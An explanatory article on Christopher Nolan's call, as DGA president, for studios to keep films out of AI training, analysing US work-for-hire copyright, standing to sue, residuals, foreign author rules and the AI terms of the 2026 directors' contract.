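# Christopher Nolan's call for film studios to protect films from AI training

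## What did Christopher Nolan ask of the studios?

Christopher Nolan directed *Oppenheimer* and *The Odyssey* and has been president of the Directors Guild of America (DGA), the union of US film and television directors and their teams, since September 2025. In a brief remark on a podcast in November 2026, he said it is the film studios' job to keep films out of AI training, because the studios own the copyrights and directors, with few exceptions, do not. A copyright owner can forbid others to copy a film, but the people who made it usually can't.

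Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from existing works. During this learning step, called training, engineers run a model over many examples, here films or parts of films, and adjust its internal numbers as they go. Training requires copies of the films, and copyright governs copying. A copyright owner is the person or company with the legal right to allow or forbid copying of a work, and for most Hollywood films that is the studio. An owner can grant a training licence, which is permission, usually paid, to use works for training.

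Directors don't own the copyrights to their films, but they have money at stake because they earn residuals. These are payments to directors, writers and actors when a film is reused after its first release, for instance on television or a streaming service. If a studio handles its copyrights badly, those payments can fall.

### The guild and the companies across the table

The DGA has more than 19,500 members. TheWrap's *Christopher Nolan Named DGA President* lists assistant directors, unit production managers (who run a shoot's budget and logistics) and stage managers among them, as well as directors. Most members will never be able to bargain personally with a studio over AI.

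According to the DGA (2025), Nolan ran unopposed, and 167 delegates at the guild's convention chose him by acclamation on 20 September 2025 to succeed Lesli Linka Glatter as president. He had been a member since 2001 and had sat on the national board since 2015. The People's Movies noted at the time of the election that he also chaired the guild's Artificial Intelligence Committee and another on directors' creative rights in cinema films. So AI was not a new subject for him in November 2026, and the "we" in the interview refers to the guild.

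The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains with the unions for the studios and streaming companies. AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) announced a tentative agreement with the actors' union in May 2026. The directors negotiated next, in their first talks with the AMPTP under Nolan. Associated Press' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026) reported that the talks took four weeks and ended on 9 June in a four-year deal, instead of the industry's usual three. The DGA (2026) said its members ratified the deal later that month by an overwhelming margin.

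When Nolan speaks of what "the studios" must do about copyright, he is addressing each company separately, because the AMPTP negotiates wages and working conditions but does not manage the companies' film libraries. Nothing obliges the companies to act alike, so one could sue an AI company while another sells it a licence.

### What Nolan said

Nolan gave the interview to the podcast *Hollywood Insiders*, and both Deadline and TheWrap reported it on 7 November 2026. According to TheWrap's report, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026), Nolan applauded the DGA and the AMPTP for negotiating "excellent language and guardrails" on AI in their contract. But he said the guild was also very focused on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights", and added, "We can't do that." The report's headline includes the line "It's down to the studios",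 which other outlets picked up.

By "We can't do that," Nolan means that the guild's members cannot protect the films' copyrights themselves, not that the guild cannot hold the studios to account. Nieuws.nl's *Christopher Nolan* (2026), a Dutch report on the same podcast, includes a longer version of the quote, in which he explains that, with few exceptions, members do not hold the rights to the films they have worked on. They can only press the studios to protect those rights.

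According to the Dutch report, Nolan also said that legislation protecting people and creators already exists, and that the studios have to make sure their own copyrights are protected under it. This is a call for enforcement, but studios would have little to enforce if copyright law turned out to permit training without a licence. The report adds that Nolan was very pleased to see, for the first time, a line in the standard text at the end of *The Odyssey* saying that the film may not be used for training.

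Some of the coverage blurred the difference between training an AI model on films and using one to recreate them. The British site Film-News.co.uk ran its story as *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*, but "recreations" is the headline writer's word, and Nolan's quoted words are about copyright and training data. A recreation is something an AI model produces, such as a scene that looks like one from *Oppenheimer*. Training happens earlier and may leave no recognisable trace in anything the model later produces. A studio can respond to recreations by waiting for an offending clip to appear and going after whoever made it, or by pressing the AI company to block such requests. To protect its films from training, it has to find out what went into the model, which is much harder, and act even if no lookalike ever appears.

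In his published remarks, Nolan did not say how studios should protect their copyrights. They might refuse all AI training, warn AI companies off, sue, or charge a proper price. The notice on *The Odyssey* suggests refusing training, while an interview Nolan gave to Deadline in early February 2026 suggests charging for it. According to *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren't Entirely Protected Against AI*, he said in the interview that directors' income and residuals depend on "the appropriate monetization of those copyrights", and that the guild was constantly asking the companies whether they were "maximizing the value" of its members' work.

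Those two aims can conflict. A studio that licensed its whole library to an AI company for a very large sum would be monetizing its copyrights, perhaps even maximizing their value, but every film in the library would end up in training data. Going by his February remarks, Nolan might count that as protection if the price were right and some of the money reached the directors, but going by his November remarks, he probably would not. A narrower reading fits both sets of remarks: AI companies should not get films without the owner's permission, and the owner has a duty to make sure of that. On this reading, Nolan has not asked the studios to promise that they will never license a film for training.

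### Is there a "next phase"?

TheWrap's headline refers to a preview of the DGA's "next phase" of AI protections, but the quotations in circulation don't explain much about what that phase involves. They don't mention a new contract clause, a bill before Congress or a deadline. The phrase could mean a demand at the bargaining table, a lobbying campaign or public pressure, though the guild's situation makes some of these more likely than others.

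This would be an odd time for a bargaining demand. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*. The two sides could agree to talk sooner, but a union that has just settled for four years usually has little leverage until the contract is close to expiring. In a statement on the ratification, quoted in TheWrap's *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*, the AMPTP praised the deal's "strong job protections" and described the spring bargaining cycle as complete.

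Lobbying is more plausible, since the guild was already doing it. In March 2024 Russell Hollander, the DGA's national executive director, called robust copyright law a crucial defence against the theft and distortion of creative work. The DGA (2024) listed stronger federal protection among the points under discussion, along with holding technology companies and platforms accountable. Nolan also said in the February 2026 interview that he wanted directors to have a voice in the legal framework for AI. But in November he said that the law already protects creators and that the owners must now use it, so he was not mainly asking for a new law. The studios have not promised the guild any help in Washington on this either. The new contract commits their senior management to lobbying, but the DGA (2026) describes this as a commitment to advocate for a federal tax incentive for film and television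 production.

Nolan's call on the podcast is therefore best described as public pressure. It carries some weight because the guild has long monitored how studios handle money that is partly owed to its members. In a letter to members a year earlier, *A Message from DGA President Christopher Nolan & National Executive Director Russell Hollander*, Nolan and Hollander (2025) wrote that audits, arbitrations and residuals enforcement had brought in millions of dollars that year which the studios would not otherwise have paid. They also named a continuing fight over "self-licensing", where a studio licenses films and programmes to an affiliated streaming platform at below-market rates. The guild does not own the films and cannot set the price, but it objects when the owner licenses them too cheaply, because its members' income depends on the price. A studio that let AI companies take its films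 for nothing would invite the same objection.

Audits and arbitrations work because a contract sets out what the studio owes and an arbitrator can order it to pay. But nothing in the published summaries of the 2026 contract obliges a studio to defend its copyrights by suing an AI company, or even to find out whether one has copied its films. The contract does require a studio to notify the guild if it decides to license a director's work for training generative AI, which gives the guild a chance to respond. That requirement doesn't apply when an AI company copies a film without asking, which is when Nolan most needs the studios to act.

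### The response

Coverage of the interview includes no response from the AMPTP, any studio or any AI company. This shows little, because Nolan named no company in the quoted remarks and demanded no specific step, so there was little to accept or refuse. Someone may also have responded privately.

The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid, and the Rights That Copyright Doesn’t Own* (2026), posted on the artists' rights blog three days after the interview, is the fullest published response. It sides with Nolan and discusses his remarks alongside a campaign by the American Federation of Musicians, whose members likewise perform on recordings that other people own. It also describes Nolan's position somewhat more broadly than the quotations do. It says the guild is also concerned that neither the licences studios grant to AI companies nor the studios' own use of AI should "overreach".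 The guild may well think so, and its contract deals with both, but the complaint in the November quotations is that studios do too little to protect their films.

The sources also differ over whom Nolan was criticising. In the interview, he compared AI to Frankenstein's monster to criticise those who want to avoid responsibility for the technology. The Trichordist quotes the sentence with "[Studios]", in square brackets, as its subject. Nieuws.nl's version has "companies", which could mean AI developers, studios or both. The Trichordist's substitution makes Nolan seem to accuse the studios of hiding behind AI, but without it the sentence reads more like a complaint about business in general, especially technology companies.

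The Trichordist adds its own point about the limits of copyright. Even if every studio did exactly as Nolan asks, a user could still tell an AI system to make a video look like a Christopher Nolan film, using his name as an instruction. A studio's copyright in a film does not by itself include rights to the director's name or identity, which in the United States fall mainly under separate state laws. The post argues that a studio may be granting rights it does not have if it licenses films knowing that the AI company will use the director's name this way.

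This could be a strong point for musicians, since listeners can often recognise a singer from a few seconds of sound. The Trichordist concedes that directors would find the argument harder to make. Hundreds of people contribute to the look and shape of a feature film, and a director would have to persuade a court that some part of it belongs to the director's identity and not to that of the cinematographer, the editor or the film itself. The post leaves open whether a request for a film in Nolan's style infringes any of his rights.

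## Why can directors not enforce the copyright in their own films?

Under American law, the author of a Hollywood film is normally the studio, because the film is a work made for hire. The copyright in such a work belongs from the start to the party that employed or commissioned its makers. This is so even if the director chose every shot and the credits call it "a film by" that director.

### How a studio becomes an author

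Section 101 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, the federal copyright statute, defines two kinds of work made for hire. The first is work that an employee prepares within the scope of the job. The second is commissioned work that falls into one of nine categories, including work commissioned as part of a motion picture, if both sides sign a document agreeing that it is made for hire.

A studio director usually counts as an employee, and the DGA negotiates on that basis. In *Responsibility for Residual Payments*, an article of the DGA's 2020 contract, the guild and the companies call the people working under the contract "Employees". That label alone doesn't make a director an employee. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, a guide for the public, the relevant facts include who supplied the tools, who controlled the working hours and whether the hiring party took tax out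 of the pay. Some directors also work through their own companies, which lend their services to the studio, and this makes it less clear who employs them. So studios routinely have directors sign a work-for-hire clause as well. If a court decided that the director was not an employee, the studio could still claim the copyright on the basis that it had commissioned the work.

Under section 201(b), the employer or commissioning party then counts as the author and owns all the rights, unless the two sides have signed an agreement to the contrary. The studio therefore owns the copyright from the start, rather than buying it from the director. Authors who sign away a copyright can often reclaim it after 35 years, but the U.S. Copyright Office explains that this right does not extend to works made for hire. The copyright in such a work lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation,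 whichever ends first. If *The Odyssey* is a work made for hire, as a studio film normally is, its copyright will run until 2121, and Nolan will never have a statutory right to claim it.

Without the hiring rule, a director might have a decent case as a co-author. A congressional report on the 1976 Copyright Act, reprinted in OpenCasebook's *Week 5*, accepted that a film would normally be a joint work of the authors who work on it. But it added that they are usually employees for hire, so the question of co-ownership would not come up.

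A director who never signed a work-for-hire agreement does not automatically own the copyright in the film. In *16 Casa Duse v. Merkin* (2015), Alex Merkin had directed a short film without such an agreement and claimed a copyright in his directing. A federal appeals court in New York held that his contribution was inseparable from the film and carried no copyright of its own. It treated the production company as the owner because the company's head had been the dominant author. The outcome could differ for a director who had controlled the whole project.

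### Who is allowed to sue?

If a director has evidence that an AI company copied one of her studio films into a training set without asking permission, can she sue?

Section 501(b) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code allows the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right under a copyright" to sue for infringement. The exclusive rights include copying, adapting, distributing and publicly showing a work. Training an AI model on a film requires copying it, so the right at issue is the right to copy, and the studio is the legal owner of that right.

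That leaves "beneficial owner", which looks more promising because the director has a continuing financial interest in the film. The congressional report on the section gives the example of an author who has handed over a copyright in exchange for percentage royalties. Residuals are also percentages, so a director who receives them might seem to qualify too.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, answered a very similar question in *Warren v. Fox Family Worldwide, Inc.* (2003). Richard Warren said he had composed about 1,914 pieces of music for the television series *Remington Steele*. His contracts gave him a fixed sum plus a share of some sales of broadcast rights. He sued, arguing that the production company had underpaid him and that the companies still showing the series were therefore infringing his copyrights. The judges agreed that a composer who assigns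 a copyright in return for royalties may remain a beneficial owner. But Warren had assigned nothing, because the production company had been the legal author from the start. The judges concluded that royalties on a work made for hire do not create an interest in its copyright.

Warren also argued that the unpaid royalties entitled him to cancel the contracts and recover the copyrights. He lost on this too, because his contracts provided for money damages and ruled out cancellation, and the judges did not think that not paying royalties amounted to a total failure to perform the contract.

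Warren was a television composer, so the ruling was not directly about directors' residuals. But the judges' reasoning depended on the hiring arrangement rather than anything specific to music, and they followed a 1987 decision by the federal appeals court in Chicago. A director who relied on her residuals would be making almost the same argument that Warren lost. The judges did accept that a contract can expressly give the maker of a work for hire a beneficial interest, and a director with such a clause could probably sue. Without one, she normally has no copyright claim, so her case would end before the court considered fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

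A studio that doesn't want to sue can't simply appoint a director, or the DGA, to enforce its copyrights in their own name. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the majority of an eleven-judge Ninth Circuit panel held that a copyright owner cannot transfer the right to sue without transferring any of the copyright. Nancey Silvers had written a television film called *The Other Woman* and considered Sony's film *Stepmom* too similar. The production company that owned her script signed over its legal claims against Sony to her but kept the copyright, so she could not sue.

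The same opinion does suggest another method. The judges explained that owners can divide exclusive rights into pieces, and that whoever owns a piece, however small, can sue to enforce it. In principle, a studio could transfer to a director the exclusive right to copy her film for AI training and keep everything else. She could then sue over any such copying that happened while she held the right. The obstacle is commercial, because the studio would be giving up the right it needs to sell a training licence.

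A director might still have a claim against the studio under her contract. The Trichordist argues that a licence under which the AI company trades on the creator's name may breach the studio's contract with that creator, including the duty of good faith that courts read into contracts. This would not help much if the AI company took the film without a licence.

### What directors stand to lose

Nolan's point in February 2026 about monetizing copyrights depends on how residuals work. According to Bedrossian in *Securing the Future*, an article the guild published in 2019, residuals for cinema films are generally a share of the gross receipts from uses outside cinemas. The *Residuals Survival Guide* from the WGA, the writers' union, gives licence fees as an example of such receipts.

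When old films began to appear on television, the studios wanted to pay residuals only once a film had made a profit. The guilds insisted on a percentage of the gross and won it in 1961. Directors today are therefore paid residuals whether or not the studio reports a profit, but only when the film brings in money.

The rates vary by market. For download sales of a television film, the guild's formula starts with one fifth of what the company receives. The company pays 1.8% of that fifth on the first 100,000 copies and 3.5% on later copies. Two thirds of the payment goes to the director, 20% to the pension plan, and the rest to the unit production manager and two assistant directors.

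If a studio licensed an online store to sell such a film and received $10 for each of 100,000 downloads, it would receive $1 million. One fifth of this is $200,000, and 1.8% of that is $3,600, of which the director would get about $2,400 and the pension plan $720. Another 100,000 downloads at the same price would bring the director about $4,670, because of the higher rate. These figures may be a little out of date, since the DGA reported residuals improvements "across all areas" in the 2026 contract.

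Suppose an AI company offers a product that makes passable films to order, and the store loses 30% of its first 100,000 download sales. (The 30% is invented.) The studio then receives $300,000 less and the director $720 less. On these numbers, the studio loses more than $400 for every dollar the director loses, so it has a much stronger financial reason to sue.

But the studio's interests can differ from the director's. Suppose the studio sells the AI company a training licence for $300,000. The studio recovers its loss, but the director recovers hers only if her contract gives her a share of the fee. In February, Nolan did not know what share directors would receive. According to *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren’t Entirely Protected Against AI*, he welcomed Disney's agreement with OpenAI because it established "the principle of licensing", but he wanted to see how the money would reach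 the members of all three unions.

Small sums per film add up to a large total. Bedrossian put the guild's total residuals at $416 million for 2018, up from $261 million a decade earlier. Home video residuals on feature films fell from $40 million in 2009 to $14 million in 2018, according to the same article, but total residuals still rose because the guild had negotiated formulas for the markets that were growing. If AI products replaced some of today's licences, the damage to directors would depend a good deal on whether the guild could negotiate a formula for those products too, and the formula would yield nothing if the AI company didn't pay the studio.

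The guild has strong protections for residuals, but these secure its members' share of the money a film earns and do not make an AI company pay for a film it has copied. Besides its audits and arbitrations, the guild vets production companies before filming and may require guarantees from parent companies or money in reserve.

### Directors who get their films back

Nolan allowed for "very few exceptions" to the rule that guild members do not own their films. The best-known recent one is Ryan Coogler's *Sinners* (2025). Coogler confirmed in interviews at the time that he had negotiated a deal under which the rights pass from Warner Bros. to him 25 years after the film's release. The statutory right to take back a copyright does not cover works made for hire, so a director in his position has to get the return written into the contract. That takes bargaining power, which Coogler had from directing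 *Black Panther*.

Even Coogler's deal would do little against AI training now, because Warner Bros. holds the right to sue until 2050. Section 501(b) lets owners sue over infringements committed while they own the copyright, so if an AI company copied *Sinners* in 2026, the claim would belong to Warner Bros. The contract could transfer old claims to Coogler along with the copyright, but copyright claims generally expire after three years, so most of them would be worthless by 2050. He would be in a much better position against anyone who copied the film after that.

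A director can have control from the start by financing the film. Francis Ford Coppola largely financed *Megalopolis* (2024) himself, reportedly for about $120 million. When the director's own company produces the film, that company can be the employer and the copyright owner. Most of the guild's members cannot realistically do this, and assistant directors and stage managers would not own the film even if its director financed it.

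### Directors as authors in Britain and France

Some other countries treat the director as an author of the film. In the United Kingdom, the producer and the principal director are joint authors of any film made since July 1994. In France, only human beings can be authors of a film, and the law presumes that the director is one of them, along with the writers and the composer of any music written for the film.

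But a director can be an author of a film without owning the copyright. If a British director is an employee, the employer is normally the first owner, and a freelance director will usually assign any share to the production company by contract. French law presumes that a film-maker who signs a production contract transfers the exclusive rights to exploit the film to the producer, unless the contract provides otherwise. So in both countries, as in the United States, the producer would normally be the one to sue an AI company.

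The differences between national laws matter in unusual cases. A British director who kept a share of the copyright would have something close to a veto, because a licence needs every co-owner's consent. French law requires authors' contracts to specify which rights they transfer and for what purposes. A French director could therefore argue that an old contract, written before anyone thought of AI training, never gave the producer the right to permit it. If that argument succeeded, the director would still hold the right and could sue over it. The producer would reply that the presumption covers every way of exploiting the film, and it is hard to say who would win.

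French directors also keep their moral rights, which protect an author's name and the integrity of the work, and which no contract can remove. In 1991 France's highest civil court sided with John Huston's heirs against the American copyright owner of his black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*. The heirs had objected to the television broadcast of a colourised version. Huston was not the film's author under US law, but the court applied the French rules on moral rights.

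The case is of limited use against AI training, because Huston's heirs were objecting to an altered film that the public would see. A copy in a training set may be perfectly faithful, and no audience watches it. A director could more naturally object to an AI-generated video that mangled a recognisable scene, but that would be an objection to the output, not to the training. Copyright law also applies country by country, so a French claim needs some infringing act in France, and an AI company may do its copying elsewhere.

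In the United States, federal law gives the makers of some artworks a limited version of these rights. Directors do not receive them because the U.S. Code's definition of a protected "work of visual art" excludes both motion pictures and works made for hire.

### Is it really only down to the studios?

Nolan's "We can't do that" is nearly right about lawsuits but less convincing as a claim about what the guild can do in general, since the DGA's own history contains a good counterexample.

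In the early 2000s, companies in the American West were renting and selling copies of Hollywood films from which they had cut the sex, violence and swearing. In 2002 one of them, fearing a lawsuit, sued first, naming Steven Soderbergh and a group of other directors. The Directors Guild of America joined the case on the directors' side. The directors did not own the copyrights, so they relied mainly on trademark law, arguing that the edited versions misused their names. The studios, which owned the films, then joined with copyright claims that the guild could not have won by itself, and in 2006 a federal judge in Colorado ruled in the studios' favour.

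The guild can also take part in other people's lawsuits without owning a copyright, by filing a friend-of-the-court brief, in which an outsider offers the judges information or arguments. In an AI case, the guild could use such a brief to explain how unlicensed training might reduce residuals, which a studio's lawyers have less reason to emphasise. Nolan's quoted remarks do not mention such briefs, but according to *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*, he predicted that the AI companies' fair use defence would not hold up in court in the longer term.

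In 1998 the Directors Guild of America persuaded Congress to require new owners and distributors of films to honour existing residuals obligations. This gave directors a legal protection tied to the copyright, though they still owned none of it. They need roughly the same kind of protection for AI training. The guild endorsed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Representative Adam Schiff introduced in April 2024 and Congress did not pass. It would have obliged AI developers to give the US Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. Disclosure would not have let directors sue, but they and the guild could have used it to identify which studios to press.

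Bargaining could in theory help directors most, because much of their weakness comes from their contracts. The guild has already won the right to be told about training licences. It could also ask for the express beneficial interest that Warren lacked, or a promise that studios will act when someone copies a member's film without permission.

The studios would have a legitimate reason to resist that last demand. A ruling that training was lawful in one badly chosen case could weaken every other copyright owner's position, so a studio may want to wait for better evidence or a better defendant. Outsiders cannot tell whether a studio is waiting for the right case or has decided not to act. Public pressure like Nolan's in November can at least force it to explain.

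## What AI protections are in the directors' contract?

The directors' contract limits how studios can use generative AI to make a film, but it gives directors much less say over whether the finished film becomes training data. A studio can't give a director's job to software, and the director is in charge of any footage that software generates. If the studio later sells an AI company a licence to train on the film, it has to tell the guild and probably has to meet to discuss pay if the guild asks, but the guild can't block the sale.

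### The 2023 sideletter

The guild negotiated its first AI rules in June 2023, a month into that year's writers' strike. They are in a sideletter, a supplementary agreement attached to the main contract. According to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, no union had made a deal on AI before.

The main rule protects jobs. Under the sideletter, a studio must keep assigning the customary duties of directors, assistant directors and other guild members to people the contract covers. The DGA (2023) told members in its summary that generative AI "does not constitute a person" for this purpose. So a studio can't use software to replace the assistant director who would normally plan the shooting schedule. But the assistant director can presumably use the software herself, and if it lets her do the work of two people, the rule doesn't obviously protect the other job.

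The sideletter also bars studios from using generative AI in connection with a film's "creative elements" without consulting the director or other employees the contract covers. "Creative elements" is a broad category, because the guild's contract defines the director's function as contributing to all of them and shaping them into a whole.

Only the last of the 2023 terms covers training. It requires studios, including their senior executives, to meet the guild at least twice a year to discuss how they intend to use generative AI, and "appropriate remuneration" for any material directed by members that may be used to train it. Directors therefore had a right to raise the question of payment three years before the 2026 contract, but the sideletter didn't require studios to tell them when their work was used for training.

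Some members were unhappy with the sideletter before they voted on it. TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* reported that they objected to the phrase "without consultation" in the guild's summary. A studio that must consult a director has to ask for her opinion but doesn't have to follow it, so it could still use an AI-generated crowd if she objected.

The guild has won stronger wording on other subjects. According to DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights*, a one-page guide for television directors, a company needs the director's consent to make a stunt in the shooting script more difficult. The guide lists only a duty to consult on generative AI.

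However, much of a director's authority has always rested on consultation. If a company wants to use special photographic processes, probably the nearest older equivalent to AI, it has to inform the director and let her take part in considering them. As with AI, she has no veto. Producers generally need the director's cooperation to finish the film, so they have reason to take her objections seriously, although this helps a famous film director more than someone hired for a single television episode. About 87% of the members who voted in 2023 approved the contract.

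### What did the 2026 contract add?

The 2026 contract, which members ratified on 25 June, keeps the 2023 rules in force. The memorandum of agreement (AMPTP, 2026) renews all sideletters except where the two sides expressly agreed otherwise, and the DGA confirmed in its announcement that the 2023 AI safeguards continue. The phrase "without consultation", which some members disliked, will therefore remain in the contract for another four years.

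The biggest change for directors at work is that they control AI-generated footage. The guild's guide sums this up as "footage is footage", meaning the director has the same role whether a camera, a computer or some other technology created the images.

This matters because many of a director's rights are tied to photography. A film may have only one director, who must direct all of the principal photography originally scheduled. Without the new term, a studio might have argued that a computer-generated sea battle was not photography, and had an effects company make it to a producer's instructions. The director can now insist on directing the battle.

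"Control" may still be too strong a word for what directors have. According to the guild's guide, a production's use of AI does not weaken the director's existing creative rights, so she has the same power over generated footage as over filmed footage. A studio can usually change a film after the director has delivered her cut. The post-production version of the guide, DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), says that television directors must receive each completed cut that later goes to the studio, network or streaming service. They can then see what has happened to their work and complain about it, but receiving a cut does not give them the right to approve it.

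A studio negotiating a director's employment must also disclose whether and how it will use AI on the project, TheWrap reported. The timing helps because a director has the most bargaining power before she signs, when she can turn the job down, ask for more money or try to write limits into her contract. If the studio changes its plans during the shoot, she has to rely on its duty to consult her. The disclosure covers the use of AI to make the film, so the studio wouldn't necessarily have to tell her if it hopes to license the film for AI training afterwards.

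The contract also sets up an employer-funded "skills enhancement" programme to train members in using AI. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reported that both sides expected it to be running by the end of 2026. The 2023 rule reserves directors' duties for people, and a director who must take charge of AI-generated footage needs to know how the tools work. Some members may still see the programme as paying them to get used to a technology they oppose.

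None of these terms keeps films out of training data, and the published terms don't restrict studios to AI tools whose makers licensed their training data. A director could be in charge of a shot generated by a model trained on other directors' films without permission.

### What must a studio do when it licenses films for training?

The 2026 contract includes a clause on training licences, though the guild left it out of the highlights it published in June. Press accounts of the clause differ. The Miami Herald mentioned only that studios must notify the guild. According to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, studios also agreed to meet the guild and bargain over any compensation that may be due to its members.

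Neither account quotes the clause, but the writers' clause, whose full text is public, is a good guide to what it probably requires. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* calls the directors' term consistent with what the writers and actors had already agreed to, and *DGA Responds to Slump by Limiting TV Actors From Taking Director Jobs* (2026) reports that the directors' terms on notice of AI training closely resemble theirs.

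The directors' AI terms probably closely resemble those of the other unions because of the order of the talks. In 2023 the directors settled their AI terms before anyone else. According to TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle* (2026), the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, opened this round, partly to leave more time for AI, and the directors came last. By then the studios had agreed on wording with two other unions and had little reason to offer the directors something better.

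The writers' memorandum of 4 April between the WGA and the AMPTP (WGA, 2026) requires a company to give the guild written notice if it grants certain kinds of training licence. If the guild asks for a meeting, the company must discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements.

If the directors' clause works the same way, the Miami Herald's account is incomplete, because a studio has to do more than send a letter. But "bargain" probably overstates the duty. Under the writers' text, the two sides "discuss" the licence, and the words "if any" mean the writers may get nothing. The directors' guild has used these terms loosely. On the highlights page of its 2023 summary, it wrote that the twice-yearly meetings were to "discuss and negotiate over AI", but in the detailed section it mentioned only discussion.

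The choice of word has some legal importance. Under US labour law, an employer with a duty to bargain must do so in good faith and must give the union the relevant information it needs. A guild with a right to bargain would therefore have a stronger claim to see what the AI company was paying. It still couldn't insist on a share, because the law doesn't require either side to make a concession. The writers' clause leaves these points open to dispute, because it waives none of the guild's or the companies' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and bargaining.

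### Which deals does the clause cover?

The writers' clause applies only when a company grants an outside business a licence, in return for compensation, to train an AI system that is commercially available to the public and creates new material.

Suppose a studio sells a video-generation company the right to train its public app on 500 films. If the films were scripts, the studio would clearly have to notify the writers' guild, and the directors' clause presumably works the same way for films. But if the company used the films to build a private model for the studio's effects department, the studio wouldn't have to give notice, because the public couldn't use the model, even though an outside company had still trained an AI system on the films. Lionsgate's 2024 deal with the AI company Runway, for a custom model based on the studio's own library, seems to be of this second kind.

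The writers' clause covers only licences to a "non-affiliated third party", so it doesn't apply to in-house training. A studio can train its own model on its own films, or pass them to a sister company, without telling the guild. This could become a large gap, because Amazon Studios is listed in both the writers' and the directors' agreements and Amazon also develops AI models. If the directors' clause has the same exception, Amazon could train a public video model on every film its studio owns without having to send a notice. The guild already has a similar problem in streaming, where it objects to studios licensing films cheaply to their own platforms.

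The renewed 2023 sideletter provides for meetings that cover payment for any member-directed material that may be used in training, and the guild's summary mentions no exception for in-house models. The guild can therefore ask a studio about its own training at the next meeting. But without a notice, the guild would need to suspect the training before asking about it.

Other arrangements are harder to classify. If an AI company gave a studio free use of its software instead of cash, the studio and the guild could disagree about whether that was compensation. A studio that sued an AI company might accept a settlement for past copying without licensing future training. It would receive money because of the films, but might not have granted the kind of licence the clause describes.

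It is also unclear how far back the clause reaches. An AI company would probably want a studio's whole library, most of which will have been made under earlier contracts. The writers' notice applies to scripts "covered by this Agreement". Elsewhere, the memorandum limits its terms on minimum pay and rights in material to scripts written under jobs that began on or after 2 May 2026, with some exceptions. A studio might argue that it owed no notice for a script from 1995. The guild would reply that a duty to notify is neither minimum pay nor a right in the script. That seems the better argument, but an arbitrator might have to decide. If the directors' clause covered only films made since July 2026, it would exclude nearly every film a studio could license today.

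### Can the guild refuse?

There is no sign that the directors' guild has a veto. The writers' clause does not require their guild's agreement, and no published account describes such a requirement for the directors. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), an analysis by an employment law firm, describes the directors' term as a transparency obligation.

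The guild may not hear about a licence in time to object. A company owes the writers a notice if it "grants" a licence, but the clause sets no deadline, so the notice could arrive after the AI company already has the material. Engineers can't easily remove a film's influence from a trained model, so a late objection would do little for a director who wanted her film left out. According to the Miami Herald, the studio notifies the guild when it "decides" to license a director's work. That would be earlier and more useful, but the wording may only be a reporter's paraphrase.

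The guild's contract sets only minimum terms, so a sought-after director can still ask for a veto over training in her personal contract.

### How do the writers' and actors' terms compare?

The table shows what each union's 2026 agreement provides when a studio licenses members' work for AI training. The writers' row is based on the text of their memorandum, while the other two are based on press and law-firm accounts.

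| | Notice | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Yes, to the guild | None reported | No set share; the studio must meet the guild about compensation |
| Writers | Yes, in writing, for paid licences to outside companies for public AI systems | No | No set share; the company must discuss "remuneration, if any" on request |
| Actors | Reportedly similar to the writers' | None reported for training; required for certain uses of digital replicas | No set share reported for training; the studio must reportedly bargain over compensation |

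Actors' strongest protection covers digital replicas rather than AI training. A digital replica is a computer-generated version of a performer's voice or appearance. Jackson Lewis reports that the 2026 agreement requires consent for certain uses of replicas and contains extensive rules on payment and security. Actors can demand consent for replicas more easily than directors can for training licences, because a replica imitates an identifiable person and state laws protect people's names and likenesses, while the film a director wants to protect belongs to the studio.

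Directors appear better protected than actors against being replaced by AI. According to the same analysis, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play has to go through a bargaining process, which implies that the producer may sometimes succeed. The directors' sideletter, by contrast, requires a person to do the director's job.

In 2023 the writers' guild reserved the right to claim that using its members' scripts to train AI breaches their contract or other law. The writers can therefore have a right to be told about licences without accepting that studios are free to grant them.

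None of the three unions appears to have won a fixed share of training fees. TheWrap reported that the AMPTP refused to share revenue from public-facing AI models. Insiders told the outlet that the studios had not yet worked out how to profit from licensing to AI companies and did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals. One recent example of the difficulty was Disney's partnership with OpenAI, which had collapsed earlier in the year.

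### How much is a notice worth?

Nolan praised the contract's AI language in November, Lindsay reported. But a notice doesn't help a director who wants to keep her films out of AI training, because the guild only learns of a decision that someone else makes.

It would also be hard to punish a studio for failing to send one. The guild could presumably take the breach to arbitration, but it would struggle to show what its members had lost, because the clause doesn't promise them any money. The guild would also have to find out about the licence first. The three guilds' joint audit programme, which the studios help to fund, might be useful, since an auditor checking residuals could come across a training fee in a studio's accounts. The writers' memorandum renews that programme on condition that all three guilds agree to keep paying for it.

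Confidentiality is a less obvious weakness. The guild influences studios on copyright mainly through public pressure, as in Nolan's interview, which works best with names and figures. Under the writers' clause, the companies can insist on a confidentiality agreement before they discuss a licence. A guild might therefore know how little a studio had charged for its films but be unable to disclose it. It could perhaps still announce that the licence existed, because the writers' text applies confidentiality to the meeting, not the notice.

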